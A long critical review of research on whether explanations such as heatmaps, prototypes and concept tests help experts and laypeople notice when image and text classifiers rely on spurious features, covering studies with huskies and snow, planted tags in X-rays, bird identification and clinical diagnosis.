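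They also think that most tasks do not allow easy verification. Anyone can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but even if a heatmap on a wren highlights the eyebrow, the viewer still has to know which species has a white one. But a practitioner can look up that single fact in a field guide without becoming an ornithologist.

### One photograph or the whole model

Both theorems concern a single input, but someone who inspects a classifier usually wants to know how it will behave on thousands, including some from places where nobody has tested it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this wider understanding is often the real aim.

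The difference matters most in emulation tasks. A developer who knows the right answer does not need a heatmap to see that one label is wrong, but may need it to work out how far the model's fault extends. If the network called this Marsh Wren a House Wren because of a garden fence, it may also mislabel other birds on fences. The appendix describes debugging as a series of cases, each of which slightly changes the developer's view of $g$ and $z$.

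The appendix extends the negative conclusion to discovery tasks, arguing that without intuitions, a person who sees many predictions and explanations can learn more about $g$ but not about $f$ or $z$. The appendix discusses this claim without proving it, and the claim is convincing only if nobody reveals the right answers. After a thousand articles, the alien would know well how the model behaves but still have no idea what a sport is. But if the articles came with their correct topics, the alien could count how often the model was wrong when it relied on "basketball". Tests on labelled data work in a similar way.

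Lai and colleagues tried something similar with people, giving some participants ten hotel reviews to classify as real or fake. After each guess, the participants saw the correct answer, the model's answer and the words that had mattered to the model. They then classified 20 new reviews without help. Of the 480 participants in the study, some received written guidelines as well as the examples or instead of them, and a sixth received no training. Accuracy after training was about 60%, higher than without it, while the model scored 86%. Only two of the five kinds of training produced a statistically significant improvement, written guidelines and examples that the researchers picked at random. In a smaller study with interviews, all 12 people who saw examples were confused about why certain words pointed to fake reviews. They could learn that a word mattered without understanding why, which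 would make it hard to predict when the pattern would stop working.

A model can also be right for a bad reason. The network that used a metal token to detect pneumonia may have labelled a given X-ray correctly, in which case $z$ is 0 and there was no error to find. Relying on the token causes errors when the network is used at another hospital. The theorems do not directly cover this case, but the alien would be no better able to object to the token than to "basketball".

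### When the knowledge has to be available

The theorems do not require a person to have the relevant knowledge *before* they see an explanation. Chen and colleagues chose the word "intuition" over "prior" partly because an explanation can sometimes bring an intuition to mind. They write that intuitions about relevance and mechanism would not have been useful without the explanation. A practitioner asked to list everything a bird classifier should ignore might never think of garden fences, but could still recognize a fence as a poor reason when an explanation highlights one.

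The knowledge can also belong to someone other than the practitioner. If the practitioner shows the heatmap to an ornithologist the next day, the ornithologist's intuitions serve as $H$ in the argument, provided that nobody has acted on the label in the meantime. The theorems therefore count against the view that an explanation is enough for someone who knows nothing of the task, but they do not support the stronger view that practitioners must learn the expected reasons before inspecting the model.

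The stronger view is more convincing when a feature is missing. The heatmap that covered the whole wren gave a novice no reason to think about the bird's eyebrows or to consult anyone.

### The experiment with hidden feature names

Chen and colleagues also tested how people respond to explanations when they have intuitions about the task and when they don't. They recruited 242 American adults through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. Each person saw eight short profiles and predicted whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile came with a prediction and an explanation that named the more important of two features. Participants believed that these came from an AI model, but the researchers had written them.

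For 136 participants, the features were labeled education and age. Half the profiles described people in their mid-twenties with a master's degree, and half people in their late forties who had only been to middle school. The other 106 participants saw the same profiles with the feature names removed, so a young graduate might appear as 0.85 on "feature A" and 0.13 on "feature B". This group knew they were predicting income but had little basis for deciding which feature should matter.

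Chen and colleagues expected people without intuitions to follow the model more. They report that this group, which did not see the names, agreed with 70.64% of the model's predictions, compared with 54.32% for the group that did. However, a table in their appendix that breaks down the same results by type of profile shows the group without names agreeing between 39% and 49% of the time, or about 45% on average. Each participant answered one question of each type, so this average should match the reported 70.64%. If the table is correct, hiding the names made people less likely to agree with the model. The comparison is not reliable evidence until someone explains the discrepancy.

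The rest of the results come from 70 people in the group with names who thought income rises with education and age, and education matters more. The table below describes the four combinations using the young graduate, but each figure also includes the matching profile of an older person with little education.

| Prediction for the young graduate | Feature given as the reason | Agreement with the model |
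|---|---|---|
| High income | Education | 90.71% |
| High income | Age | 83.57% |
| Low income | Age | 25.00% |
| Low income | Education | 22.14% |

The large drop between the top two rows and the bottom two does not show that anyone used the explanations, because these participants would probably have predicted a high income for the graduate anyway and could have rejected the opposite answer without reading the reason. Chen and colleagues point this out and rely instead on the comparison between the first two rows, where the prediction is the same and only the reason changes. Agreement was about 7 percentage points lower when the reason conflicted with people's intuitions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

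This is evidence that intuitions affect how people respond to an explanation, but the effect is small. For the young graduate alone, nearly three in four participants still accepted the prediction of a high income when the stated reason was age. They knew enough to see that this reason was strange, but they seem to have mostly judged the prediction rather than the reason.

The researchers measured whether people agreed with the model but not whether they were right, so the experiment cannot show that intuitions helped anyone detect an error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not directly substantiate our primary theorems". An experiment could hardly do so, since the theorems describe what a perfectly rational person could learn under certain assumptions, but it can show how far real people fall short of that.

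Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 people predict what type of forest covers a piece of land. The effects of explanations differed greatly between the two tasks, and Wang and Yin link this to how much people knew about each subject. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expertise.

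Accuracy has problems as a measure too. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers gave people deliberately wrong explanations, and finds that the researchers measured how accurate people were with the model's help, not how well they understood the model. When accuracy fell, people might have misunderstood the model or just trusted it differently. Most of the tasks also involved pictures or logic, where participants could often see for themselves that an answer was wrong, which a practitioner looking at wrens may not be able to do.

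## Experiments in which the flaw is hidden from the inspector

Researchers can test whether people detect a model's bad reasons by training a classifier to rely on a spurious feature, then asking people to inspect it without telling them about the flaw. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they know what an inspector should find.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They trained it on only 20 photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

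The inspectors were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels. Eight labels were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, which fits a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour around one photograph and shows the patches that mattered most. They answered the same questions again.

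Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow or the background. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The students didn't need to know how a wolf's head differs from a husky's, only that standing on snow doesn't make a dog a wolf, which is common knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues chose students trained in machine learning because the task called for some familiarity with spurious correlations. Someone without that training might have noticed the snow and thought the classifier was right to use it.

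The experiment is weaker evidence for explanations than its fame suggests. Nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanations, probably helped by the classifier's two mistakes. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. At least one student must also have named the snow and trusted the classifier anyway, since 25 of the 27 students named the snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

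In the same paper, laypeople did well with text. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism scored 94.0% on posts from the same collection, but 57.3% on websites about the two subjects. The posts contained clues, such as message headers and authors' names, that the websites lacked. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked them which words the classifier should stop using. The workers had no training in machine learning and did not know about the test on websites. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, the classifiers did much better on the websites. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove. Roughly 200 words were removed on average, and at least half the workers had picked 174 of them. Basic knowledge of religion is enough to see that an author's name is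 a poor guide to whether a text is Christian.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Snow is easy to see and name. Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when the bad feature is harder to spot, or missing from the images the practitioner inspects. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

They used hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in these images: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. Each signal marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag "MGH" on images of children who had not reached puberty.

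Planting a signal does not guarantee that a network will use it, so they checked with a spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x+c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's label for an image without the signal, $x+c$ is the same image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class that the signal marked in training. To estimate the score for the tag, one pastes it onto untagged X-rays that the network assigns to other age groups and counts how many switch to pre-puberty. A network counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

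Adebayo and colleagues then compared heatmaps using three measures of similarity. The known-signal measure compares a flawed network's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, so a high score is good. The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of a flawed and a normal network for an image without the tag. A high score is bad because the flawed network then looks normal. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' heatmaps for a tagged image. A high score is again bad, because a practitioner might wrongly conclude that the normal network uses the tag.

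All three use the structural similarity index, a measure of how alike two pictures look. As a rule of thumb, the paper treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag. Its first three columns cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which estimate how the label's score responds to small changes in each pixel. The last column covers guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

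| Measure | Hands | Knees | Dogs | Guided backpropagation, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.32–0.39 in X-rays of hands and knees | | 0.39–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |

A practitioner who suspects the tag and opens a tagged image therefore has a fair chance of seeing the heatmap highlight it. Someone who suspected a blurred background would find it much harder to confirm from a heatmap, because the blur's known-signal scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35.

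A heatmap that highlights the tag is also weak evidence that the network uses the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from both normal and flawed networks with the ideal tag-only heatmap. For the dogs, plain gradients scored 0.76 on normal networks and only 0.71 on flawed ones. A dog breeder who looked at such a heatmap would be right that a tag is a bad reason for calling a dog a beagle, but could easily be wrong that the network had used it, and knowing more about dogs would not help the breeder avoid that mistake.

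### What a difference between heatmaps can show

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that these methods do not reveal a signal the practitioner doesn't know about. The scores are an odd basis for this. Apart from guided backpropagation, they lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, or barely above it. Flawed and normal networks *did* produce different heatmaps, even for images with no tag. (Guided backpropagation is a special case, since earlier research had found that methods of its type take little account of a network's higher layers.)

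The conclusion may still be right, because a difference between two heatmaps need not reveal its cause. The engineer has only one network, so she can't compare its heatmap with a normal network's. Even if she had both, the X-ray in front of her would contain no tag for a heatmap to highlight. She might see that one heatmap highlights the kneecap and the other the gap between the bones, but that difference wouldn't lead her to suspect text in the corner of some other X-ray.

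The blur results support the same conclusion. For all three gradient methods and all three tasks, the cause-for-concern scores were lower for the blur than for the tag. If dissimilar heatmaps were enough to alert people, the blur would be easier to catch than the tag.

Two normal networks may also differ from each other. Pazzani and colleagues trained two bird networks from different starting values, and each relied on a different, genuine field mark. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind but do not report how similar the normal networks' heatmaps were to one another, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the tag.

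Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether a classifier could tell from a single explanation if a network was flawed. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes, then tested the classifier on networks that were not used in its training. With heatmaps, it was right about 99% of the time or more on one dataset and 72% to 83% of the time on the other. On the first dataset, it did almost as well with clean images from classes unrelated to the signal, where Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign that a person might use. So the flaw leaves a systematic trace, at least in these simple networks. But the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with exactly the flaw it was looking for, and the engineer has no such examples.

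Cardozo and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the similarity scores. In their test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the cause-for-concern measure. Adebayo and colleagues had found that two random images score below 0.00023, and based their rule of thumb on this. A score of 0.35 is hard to interpret if noise can score near either end of the scale, presumably depending on how the researchers prepare the heatmaps.

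Sometimes the difference points to the cause. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on pictures in which a white square in one corner marked the cars. It scored 98.0% on marked test images and 63.0% on clean ones. On clean images, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap still fell in that empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simpler saliency map. The brightest point rarely fell there for a network trained without the square. Anyone who saw the heatmap highlight an empty corner in picture after picture would suspect a problem, even without knowing about the square or much about cars. This works because the square was always in the same place. A blur has no such location, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

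Cause-for-concern scores are measured on images without the tag, so the engineer also can't discover it the easiest way, by opening an image that has one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. When they do, the flawed model will score well on accuracy, but a handful of test images will probably include the tag, which helps someone who looks at explanations. The engineer's main difficulty would then be to recognize the tag as a problem, or to work out that the highlighted patch is not a false alarm. Using images without the tag is a fair test only if the artefact is rare or the hospital removed it before handing over the data.

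### Knowing the flaw and knowing the good reasons

Adebayo and colleagues also tested people. They recruited 200, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and asked them to rate a dog breed classifier from 1 (definitely would not recommend it for use) to 5 (definitely would). They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, influential training images, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept for which the user has supplied example pictures. These are the median ratings:

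| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning. That is fair if "worked" means "got people to reject the model", but the explanations did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV results rated the flawed model 3 and the normal one 4, while people who saw only predictions rated both 4. Influential images seem to have made people warier of both models. The warning alone did not help, since people who had it but saw no explanations rated the flawed model above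 the normal one.

Ratings are also an indirect measure of what people noticed. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The student who mentioned the snow but still trusted the classifier did much the same. Some of the participants who gave a 3 or a 4 may have spotted the tag and decided it didn't matter.

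Adebayo and colleagues varied only whether people were warned about a possible flaw, so their study doesn't show that inspectors need domain expertise. An expert's special knowledge is mostly of the good reasons for a judgment, not of the flaws a model might have. An engineer who has read about networks that exploit hospital tags can check for one without knowing any anatomy, while a radiologist who knows exactly which joints reveal a child's age may never have thought about tags. Adebayo and colleagues recorded participants' experience with machine learning but do not report how much they knew about dogs, so the study can't show whether a breeder would have done better. To find out, researchers would need to test breeders and novices, with and without the warning.

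Another result in the paper comes closer to testing whether knowing the good reasons helps, though it involved no people. For the hand X-rays, the TCAV concepts were six regions that a radiologist inspects to judge a child's age, including the wrist and the finger joints, so they were in effect a list of expected reasons. Adebayo and colleagues compared how flawed and normal networks ranked on these concepts and found no statistically significant difference. Someone had to add the tag as its own concept to catch it. The test may have been too weak to find a difference, but the result makes sense, because a model can use every feature on an expert's list and a bad one as well. The flawed network still needed the joints to separate the four age groups that never carried a tag.

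Sixt and colleagues invented two block-shaped animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs, and taught every participant this difference with a short video. The network in the experiment also relied on the animals' colour and, to a lesser degree, on the shape of the blocks. Participants had to say whether each of five attributes, such as colour or background, was relevant to the network.

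Of the 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers. Those who saw only a grid of pictures, sorted by the network's score, got 80.8% of the answers right. But only 59% of them recognized that colour mattered, even though they knew the right feature and the question named the wrong one. Counterfactual images, altered to shift the network's score, raised this to 82%, although overall accuracy, at 84.5%, was not significantly better than with the grid. People who saw automatically discovered concepts got about 32% right, worse than guessing.

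Some participants reasoned that if colour mattered, every Peeky would be the same colour, and most of them missed colour's influence. Others thought in terms of probabilities, which helped them understand the exceptions. As with the huskies, some understanding of how classifiers use correlations may have helped more than knowing more about the animals.

Newer studies often tell the inspector what flaw to look for, or have no inspector. *DEXTER* (2025) had 100 crowd workers rate written reports about a classifier on how well they reflected the presence or absence of bias, so the workers knew what to look for. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in recordings of emotional speech. The explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the paper infers that they would expose the problem to a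 developer who knew nothing about it. But the researchers did not test this with developers; they scored the explanations against the coughs' known positions. The explanation for a normal model also gave the cough some weight, so a developer could have mistaken that model for a flawed one.

Some methods summarize what a model associates with a whole class, so the inspector doesn't have to pick the right image. *Attri-Net* (2024) displays what a chest X-ray model associates with each disease. When the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to images of enlarged hearts, the text was legible in the display for that disease. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses language models to describe the sounds that influenced a classifier's predictions, then lists the descriptions that recur. In one case, the list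 showed that a model was using laughter to detect applause. A practitioner can read such a list without suspecting a flaw beforehand, but still has to decide whether laughter is a bad reason to predict applause, given that audiences often laugh and clap in the same recording.

### Predicting a model and judging it

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided ratings of trust altogether. They tested whether people could learn to predict a classifier's labels. Their 1,150 participants were Mechanical Turk workers, and each took part in three short sessions. In each session they studied five images with the classifier's labels, usually along with heatmaps, then guessed its labels for seven new images without any heatmaps. The usefulness of an explanation method is the ratio

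$$\text{Utility}=\frac{P(\text{correct guess after training with explanations})}{P(\text{correct guess after training without them})}$$

averaged, in effect, over the three sessions. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. One control group saw maps of whatever is eye-catching in an image, which had nothing to do with the classifier. These maps did not help in the husky task, so merely having something colourful to look at is not enough.

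For the husky task, Colin and colleagues used a classifier with the same bias as before. It mislabeled half of the images they showed, so people couldn't score well just by telling wolves from huskies. By the third session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly guessed 84.1% of its labels, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without explanations.

The second task was harder for laypeople. The classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't separate by overall shape, so participants had to notice details such as veins and leaf edges. In the second session, they guessed 76.8% of the labels correctly without explanations and 88.7% with the best heatmaps. They had learned something about how the network classified leaves without being taught any botany.

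No method helped people with the third task, telling kit foxes from red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where a network finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If the ears light up for both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. In support of this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. *CRAFT* (2022) repeated the three tasks with explanations that use groups of similar image patches to try to show what the evidence is. Accuracy in the last husky session rose to 95.5%, but on the foxes it was 49.4%, below the 58.8% for people without explanations. The patches may still have been too coarse.

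Learning to predict a model is different from judging it. Colin and colleagues never told participants the correct labels, because these don't help predict the classifier's output. Someone who answered "wolf" for every snowy picture would get a perfect score even if they thought snow was a good way to recognize wolves. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the explanations improved people's estimates of the model's labels, $g^H$, which does not by itself improve their estimates of its errors, $z^H$.

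With the huskies, the step from learning what the classifier uses to judging whether it should is so short that it is easy to overlook. Once people know that the classifier uses snow, common sense is enough to see that this is a bad idea. With the leaves, a layperson might take the first step but not the second. They might discover that the network relies on the veins near a leaf's edge and have no idea whether that feature is reliable in the two families or an accident of which specimens somebody photographed. But they could now ask a botanist a precise question. Conversely, a radiologist could condemn a network's use of a tag on one X-ray without being able to predict its label for the next.

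Knowing the subject can even interfere with predicting a model's output. *ConSim* (2025) replaced the human participants with language models, which read texts and had to guess how a classifier had labelled them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended this work, and found that the language models mostly seemed to solve the classification task themselves. On several datasets, they matched more than 70% of the classifier's labels when given only the class names, with no explanations or examples. Half of the classifier's labels were wrong, so always answering correctly would have matched only 50%. The language models apparently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations improved the predictions of three of the four language models only slightly.

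When the class names were hidden, the best "explanation" simply named the class the classifier had chosen. This let the language model work out what "Class 1" stood for but revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. Explanations made the clearest difference when the right answer was hard to tell, as with comments that might express either anger or annoyance.

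## What experts notice in explanations, and what they miss

The people who inspected huskies, dog breeds and leaves in those experiments were mostly students and crowd workers, so the results can't show what a domain expert would have noticed. Other researchers have compared people who know a subject with people who don't, or have tested experts on their own, but they usually asked the experts to use a model's predictions rather than audit the model. An auditor wants to know what the model relies on across many inputs and whether it is fit for use, whereas a user, such as a doctor with a patient, has to decide whether to accept its label in a single case. How experts use predictions is only indirect evidence of how they would audit a model, because a doctor can reject a label without wondering why the model gave it, or notice a bad reason and accept the label anyway.

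### Checking labels in an unfamiliar script

*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) came fairly close to testing an audit. Its 96 participants, all native English speakers, checked a classifier's labels for handwritten digits. Each person judged 21 ordinary digits and 21 digits in Kannada, an Indian script. In each set, 12 labels were correct and nine were wrong. As an explanation, participants saw the three training images that had most influenced each label. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct, and how helpful the explanation was.

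Participants caught 77% of the classifier's errors on ordinary digits but only 43% on Kannada digits. They recognized nearly 100% and 90% of the correct labels, respectively. These percentages seem to leave out neutral ratings. Since the same people judged both scripts, differences in ability or effort between groups can't explain the gap.

The participants had seen a typical image of each Kannada digit with its name, but they lacked a sense of how much a digit can vary before it turns into a different one. English readers know that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom, and that a closed loop at the top would make it an 8. One picture of each digit can't teach this. A practitioner with a field guide is in a similar position. They can look up that a Marsh Wren has a white eyebrow, but perhaps not how faint the eyebrow can look in a poor photograph. Looking up a single fact may therefore help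 less than one would hope.

Participants had some idea that they were less able to judge Kannada, since their ratings of Kannada labels moved towards the middle of the scale. But they spent no longer on Kannada errors than on errors in the familiar script (about 15 seconds for both), and they rated the explanations for Kannada errors as no less helpful. Their trust in the classifier did not differ between the scripts.

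Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people spot errors in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment can't establish this, because everyone saw explanations, so there was no comparison group. It does show that a large gap remained between people who knew the material and people who didn't, even with similar examples to look at. It also tested only whether people could recognize a wrong label, so a classifier that gave the right label for a bad reason would have passed.

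### Birders who already had the right answer

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people rely on a bird classifier. (XAI is short for "explainable AI".) They recruited 136 people through birding groups, conservation groups and Prolific. Based on a six-bird quiz, they classed 83 as experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 as non-experts, who averaged 39%.

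Each participant identified 12 birds from photographs. After each answer, they saw the classifier's label with an explanation and answered again. Some participants got a computer-written description of the bird, and others got the three most similar training photographs. The researchers picked the photographs so that half of the classifier's labels were wrong, although the classifier was right about 86% of the time on the bird families they drew from.

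The table gives the share of birds that participants identified correctly. The figures for people working alone follow from the gains that Morrison and colleagues report. The classifier alone scored 50%.

| Group and type of explanation | Alone | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, descriptions | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, similar photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts, descriptions | 6.3% | 45.8% |
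| Non-experts, similar photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |

The experts and the classifier did better together than either did alone. Non-experts gained far more than experts but still scored below 50%, so they would have done better by copying all the classifier's labels.

The researchers also varied whether the explanation fitted the label. They called a description incorrect if it included a feature the named species lacks, such as a grey head on a Cerulean Warbler. They called a set of three photographs incorrect if at least two showed another species. An explanation that is incorrect in this sense can still be faithful, because the classifier may really have found the bird most similar to photographs of another species.

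In the most surprising result, experts who had identified a bird correctly and then saw a wrong label kept their own answer 57% of the time when the similar photographs did not fit that label, but only 29% of the time when they did. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its averages and regression match these figures. The percentages come from fairly few decisions, because 42 experts saw three birds of each kind and only the birds they had first identified correctly count.

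One of the paper's examples suggests a reason for the difference. The classifier called a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three similar photographs in its explanation showed Tennessee Warblers. The researchers counted this explanation as incorrect, yet an expert could get the right answer from it. Such cases seem to have been common, since the photographs conflicted with the pictured bird only 40% of the time when both the label and the explanation were wrong. Experts may often have kept their answer because the photographs supported it. When all three photographs showed the wrong species, they supported the classifier instead, and most experts gave up a correct identification.

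Non-experts had more trouble when the label was right. They were 26 percentage points less likely to switch from a wrong answer to a correct label if the photographs didn't fit that label. For written descriptions, the fit between explanation and label made no significant difference to either result. Nor did it matter whether the explanation used words like "definitely" or "might be".

Differences between people other than their knowledge of birds can also matter. In *Imperfections of XAI*, a study that also had 136 participants, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report that people's cognitive style, such as whether they handle words or images better, affected their decisions with the two types of explanation.

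### What Merlin users looked for

Kim and colleagues' interviews give more detail about what people notice in an explanation, but can't show whether anyone would have caught a real fault. They chose their 20 Merlin users to cover a range of knowledge about birding and AI. Seven were new to birding, six had a few years of experience, and seven had more experience or worked with birds. Five used, studied or worked with AI every day, and seven knew little about it.

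Ten users complained that the heatmaps were too coarse or uninformative. Eight of them were among the 13 with more birding experience, and two were among the seven beginners. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the earlier case of the wren, where only someone who knew about the eyebrow could notice that it was missing. All four users who found concepts such as "long beak" and "white body" too general also had at least a few years of experience, and they wanted birders' terms such as "rump" and "wingbars". One participant in the study by Morrison and colleagues similarly preferred the classifier to sound less certain when it described only traits that many birds share.

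Beginners could make simpler checks. One user, who worked with AI but knew nothing about birds, would not believe an identification if the explanation mentioned red feathers and the photograph showed none. Another would become sceptical if a heatmap suggested that an artefact was important.

Knowing about AI led two users, both familiar with explanation methods, to doubt whether the explanations would reflect how Merlin actually identifies birds. One felt that similar examples would be "cheating interpretability" unless the app worked by grouping similar photographs. An ornithologist could expertly judge every highlighted feature without thinking to ask whether Merlin had used it.

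Four users said the heatmaps helped them understand how the Merlin app had made a mistake. The heatmaps were mock-ups, so they could not have taught users anything about Merlin's actual mistakes. The users may have been speaking hypothetically, but feeling that one understands an error is weak evidence of understanding it.

Prototypes were the most popular explanation, and 14 of the 20 users named them as a favourite. Many liked them because they resemble how birders think and teach. Two users worried that a convincing explanation would make people stick to a wrong identification. The experts who saw three matching photographs of the wrong bird made a worse mistake and abandoned a correct identification.

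### Clinicians and a model that detected age

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model that bases its predictions on bad reasons. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, lab results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

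Researchers asked each clinician to judge two cases without AI and six with it. The advice came from a standard model in three of the six cases and from a deliberately biased model in the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. One of the biased models reported a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it as a pneumonia model. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of age, and other areas outside the lungs.

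| Advice | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased models, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the data are compatible with no benefit and also with recovering more than half of the loss. This makes Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that explanations did not mitigate the harm a little too strong. But even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done worse than with no advice at all.

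These clinicians already knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. If knowing the good reasons were enough to catch a bad one, heatmaps highlighting bones should have alerted them. The result therefore suggests that domain expertise isn't sufficient. It can't show whether expertise is necessary, since no laypeople took part.

The study is a limited test of auditing. It measured how accurately clinicians diagnosed patients, not whether they recognized the bias. A clinician could have noticed the highlighted bones, distrusted the model and still made the wrong diagnosis, as clinicians without AI did about a quarter of the time. Each person also saw only three cases from biased models, which gave them little chance to notice that the model kept diagnosing pneumonia in old people.

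### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

A heatmap can highlight bones without showing that the evidence is age. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap. Suppose a heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole, where a dermatologist finds a real sign of cancer. The dermatologist will naturally assume that the model used that sign, but it may have used a surgeon's pen mark in the same region. An expert's knowledge can then make a bad model look better, because the expert is good at finding a plausible medical reason for what the heatmap highlights.

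To narrow this gap, they built a classifier that names recognized signs, such as "thick reticular or branched lines", and outlines where it found them. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma signs. They tested it with 116 clinicians, who diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases. The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 66.2% without AI and 72.3% with the classifier's diagnoses. Adding the explanations raised it to 73.2%, but this increase was not significant.

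The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the classifier's decisions by about 18%, compared with seeing its diagnoses alone. When the classifier was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63.0% without. This increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped them catch errors. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a special magnifier, gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Accuracy fell most among those who rarely used dermoscopy.

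*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found a better result with an improved classifier that showed only its most confident explanation. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with only the classifier's diagnoses and later with its explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain of 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.013), or less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist on average. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Years of experience made no difference to the gain.

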